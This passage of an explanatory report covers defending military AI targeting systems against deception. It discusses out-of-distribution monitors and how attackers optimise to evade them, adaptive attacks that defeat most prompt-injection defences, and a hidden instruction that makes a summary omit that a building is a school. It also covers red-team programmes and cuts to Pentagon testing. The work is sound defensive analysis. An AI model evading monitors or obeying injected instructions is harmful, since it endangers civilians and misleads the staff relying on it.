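### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor checks inputs while a model is running and raises an alarm when one looks unlike the training data. One common design measures the distance *D*(*x*) between an input *x* and the training examples in the model's internal representation, and raises an alarm if *D*(*x*) exceeds a threshold *t*. A truck with zebra stripes would probably trigger the alarm, but a good decoy would probably not, because it resembles the training examples.

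Zhang and colleagues tried something similar on recorded speech. When they plotted the recordings' main statistical features, clips with crude tampering, such as added static or a lower sampling rate, were clearly separate from untouched clips. Clips altered by a calculated adversarial attack were much harder to tell from untouched ones.

An attacker who knows about a monitor can include it in the calculation:

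maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*) while *D*(*x* + *d*) stays at or below *t*.

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner defeated ten published detectors of adversarial images by designing images to fool the detector as well as the classifier. Having to fool both makes the attack harder, particularly for someone who has to paint the pattern on a truck and can't see the detector's output.

False alarms are manageable if people can resolve them quickly. Suppose the enemy in the invented district paints stripes on 60 of its launchers, and a monitor flags 90% of the striped launchers and 5% of all other vehicles. The monitor raises about 550 alarms, and about a tenth of them are real. If a reviewer can recognise a striped launcher in ten seconds, checking all the alarms takes about an hour and a half.

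These methods come mostly from civilian work. In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) list runtime monitoring among the properties that let a system degrade gradually instead of failing outright. They propose that researchers, industry and armed forces establish adversarial testing in 2026 and 2027, and validation under realistic operational conditions only by 2030.

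### Signed records of origin

Digital signatures help detect forged images, altered database entries and tampered model files. A camera or database computes a short fingerprint of each file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed. If the signed record also includes the time, place and original source, data fusion software can recognise three copies as one report and warn a user that an entry is nine years old.

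No known computer can forge a modern digital signature without the key, so an enemy would use another method. It could steal the key, bribe somebody who is allowed to sign, or put a dummy launcher in a field, where an uncompromised satellite would take a properly signed picture of it. A signature also wouldn't have stopped the faulty CrowdStrike update, which came from the genuine supplier and would have passed any check of its origin.

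Much of what a targeting staff reads will never have a signature, because captured orders, intercepted calls and social media posts come from people who have no reason to sign them. The staff can still sign its own record of when and how it obtained this material, which protects later users against changes but doesn't show that the contents are true. Signed training data can likewise contain false labels from a dishonest labeller. Filters such as AutoDetect complement signatures by looking for suspicious patterns in the images themselves, though they can miss subtle alterations.

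### Keeping instructions apart from data

The results so far come from models that recognise images, radar data or speech. For language models, the best evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 defences. Most had let almost no attacks through when their inventors evaluated them, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

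Two of the defences were meant to stop users from extracting harmful content. The other ten addressed prompt injection, and these are some of the results for them:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected commands | 96% |
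| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model screens the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate model screens the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed sets of old attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The developers' numbers were correct, but they measured resistance only to attacks that the defences already covered.

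Nasr and colleagues used software that proposed an attack, scored the result and tried again. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people. On a selected subset of the tests, the software succeeded 69% of the time, while the people collectively succeeded every time. Combining several screening models didn't stop the attacks either. Nasr and colleagues still consider screening useful against unskilled attackers.

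These results come from chatbots and assistants that do civilian office work, so they don't show whether a recognition model can withstand a patch. The attackers also had plenty of computing power and, against the screening models, could see the screen's confidence score. An enemy planting a forged order could not see that score. The MELON result suggests that secrecy helps somewhat, but the attack still succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers knew nothing about the defence.

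A stricter approach separates instructions from data in the system's design, instead of training a model to ignore commands in the data. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed one such design in 2025. One model writes the plan from the user's request alone, while another reads the untrusted documents but can't take any action. A command hidden in a document then can't make the system send an email or change a database.

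A hidden instruction could still change the text of a summary, and that text may itself cause harm when a targeting staff relies on it. If the instruction makes the model leave out the report that a building is now a school, the model has taken no forbidden action. MELON has the same gap because it compares the model's actions. The staff would have to compare the summary with the documents, for example by giving each document to a model separately and checking that the document's main facts appear in the summary.

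### Spare models and manual procedures

Running different models side by side can catch errors that only one of them makes, but the studies of separately written programs and language models showed that different models often fail together. An alternative is to keep spare models. The developer splits the training data, trains a model on each part, uses one and replaces it with another if an enemy steals it.

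Zhang and colleagues tested splitting the training data among several models and concluded that it generally does more harm than good, because each model learns from less data and is weaker as a result. The possible gain is also small. In their experiment with small photographs, an attacker who knew nothing about the model did almost as much damage as one who had stolen it, so even a perfect replacement for a stolen model would recover only about ten points of accuracy. Running one model on each image at several resolutions takes fewer resources and forces the enemy to make patches in several sizes.

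Manual procedures are the last resort if the platform stops working or nobody trusts it. They require a recent copy of the target and no-strike lists outside the platform, a way to pass orders without it, and people who know how to build a target list by hand. Those people lose the skill if they never use it. Ship crews in the Gulf lost their traditional navigation skills this way and had to relearn them.

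A useful drill would switch the platform off without warning and measure how many targets the staff can process and how many errors they make. Commanders could then plan for that number of strikes instead of discovering it during an attack. A second drill should leave the platform running but plant false entries in it, because staff who don't know they are being deceived won't switch to a backup method.

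Suppose the staff thoroughly checks a random share *s* of all entries. The chance that it misses every one of *k* planted entries is

(1 − *s*)ᵏ.

If the staff checks a random 5% of entries, it misses a single false entry 95% of the time and misses all of 20 false entries 36% of the time. Random checks are therefore better at detecting many false entries than at finding a single important one. The staff would do better to concentrate its checks on targets near civilians and on old records.

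### Military test programmes

DARPA announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in 2019. It produced theory, defences and public tools, including a test bed for trying many attacks on many defences and a collection of photographs of real printed patches. The tools make honest testing easier, but they contain known attacks, and a defence that withstands those may still fail against a new one.

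Its successor in the field is DARPA's *SABER* (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) acknowledges that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they control the data. SABER is meant to form a red team, a group that plays the enemy, and have it attack military systems in the field. AFCEA's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* says the aim is to build a model for other AI red teams to follow.

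The rules meet some objections to earlier research. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team has to consider several sensors at once. The systems under discussion were a ground vehicle with cameras and a laser scanner, and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. The team will combine hacking specialists with people who build physical deceptions. DARPA also plans to give the team different amounts of information about the target, which would show how much an attacker gains from stolen knowledge, something RAND could measure only on a toy problem.

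The public record on SABER consists mostly of plans and contracts. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that BAE Systems had received $3.9 million (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests, so its work may run into 2028. The vehicle and the drone are also much simpler than Maven, where a false report can enter through a document as well as a sensor.

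In the defence authorisation act for 2024, Congress also told the Pentagon to develop a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws in large AI models. The act for 2026, signed in December 2025, gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a security policy for its AI systems, covering threats such as data poisoning and tampering. It also called for a security framework for companies that supply AI. That 180-day deadline passed in June 2026, and it is unclear how much of this the Pentagon has put into practice. None of these provisions sets a level of attack that a targeting system must withstand.

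### Cuts to the Pentagon's independent test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new weapons work before troops receive them. It doesn't report to the service buying the weapon, which matters because both the buyer and the supplier want it to pass.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. In a memo quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025), he blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

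Accounts of the cut differ because they start from different totals. The office's staff fell from 94 people to 46, which the Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) describes as a cut of about half. Measured by authorised civilian posts, the cut was from 126 to 30, or 76%.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audited the effects of the cuts in the first half of 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the number of programmes under the test office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled others, so the staff cuts don't explain the whole drop. The office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes for new equipment. Its remaining staff told the auditors that they often worked outside their fields, and they named electronic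 warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing, as a gap. GAO (2026) adds that stopping a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

The auditors identified a risk but no case in which a faulty weapon had reached troops. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) asked Congress to consider whether the law should require the office to oversee fast-track and classified programmes. In a separate review, GAO made 13 recommendations on testing policy, such as involving testers in plans for buying weapons. The department accepted seven fully and five in part, and rejected one.

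Hegseth's case for speed has some merit. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", he said in November 2025. Zhang and colleagues draw a related lesson from radar and radio in the Second World War, when the advantage went to the side that first noticed a device had been defeated, then withdrew and replaced it. A test that takes two years is little use for a model that changes every few weeks. But their argument also depends on noticing the failure quickly, which requires testers who understand deception.

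Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (August 2026) reported that the office had removed its public reports from its website. Readers now need a Pentagon access card, although the law requires the office to publish its annual reports online. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, demanded an explanation, and critics called the removal part of a wider effort to avoid oversight.

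The official's concern is reasonable for detailed results, because they would show an enemy which disguise works. It is weaker for reports that had been public for years, since an adversary could already have copied them. Removing those reports also makes it harder for outsiders to learn whether the Pentagon has tested its AI systems against an adaptive attacker.

### Evidence a commander would need

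A commander deciding whether to rely on a targeting system under attack needs to know the conditions in which its accuracy was measured. The Brennan Center cites reports that in 2024 Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% of the time in snow. Those figures may be out of date, and they don't measure accuracy against an enemy trying to make identification harder.

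The most useful evidence would be a field test by a red team that knew the system's defences, had time to prepare, and tried decoys, paint, false positions and forged documents. The commander should ask how many attempts it made. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below about

3 / *n*.

Thirty failed attempts rule out only attack success rates above 10%. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 failed attempts. These limits apply only to attacks like the ones the testers tried, and a more skilled team might succeed quickly with a different approach.

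The test should also measure how often the sensors failed together, since separate scores for the camera and the radar don't show that. It should record how long the staff took to notice planted errors and how many targets they could process by hand. People who don't work for the supplier or the programme office should run the test, and the commander should see the failures as well as the average score.

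All of this evidence applies to one version of the system. After each update, testers could rerun the most successful old attacks within hours, although a full red-team test would take longer. Until they finish, the commander could require confirmation from a second kind of sensor and a check of the original records for every target the new version proposes.
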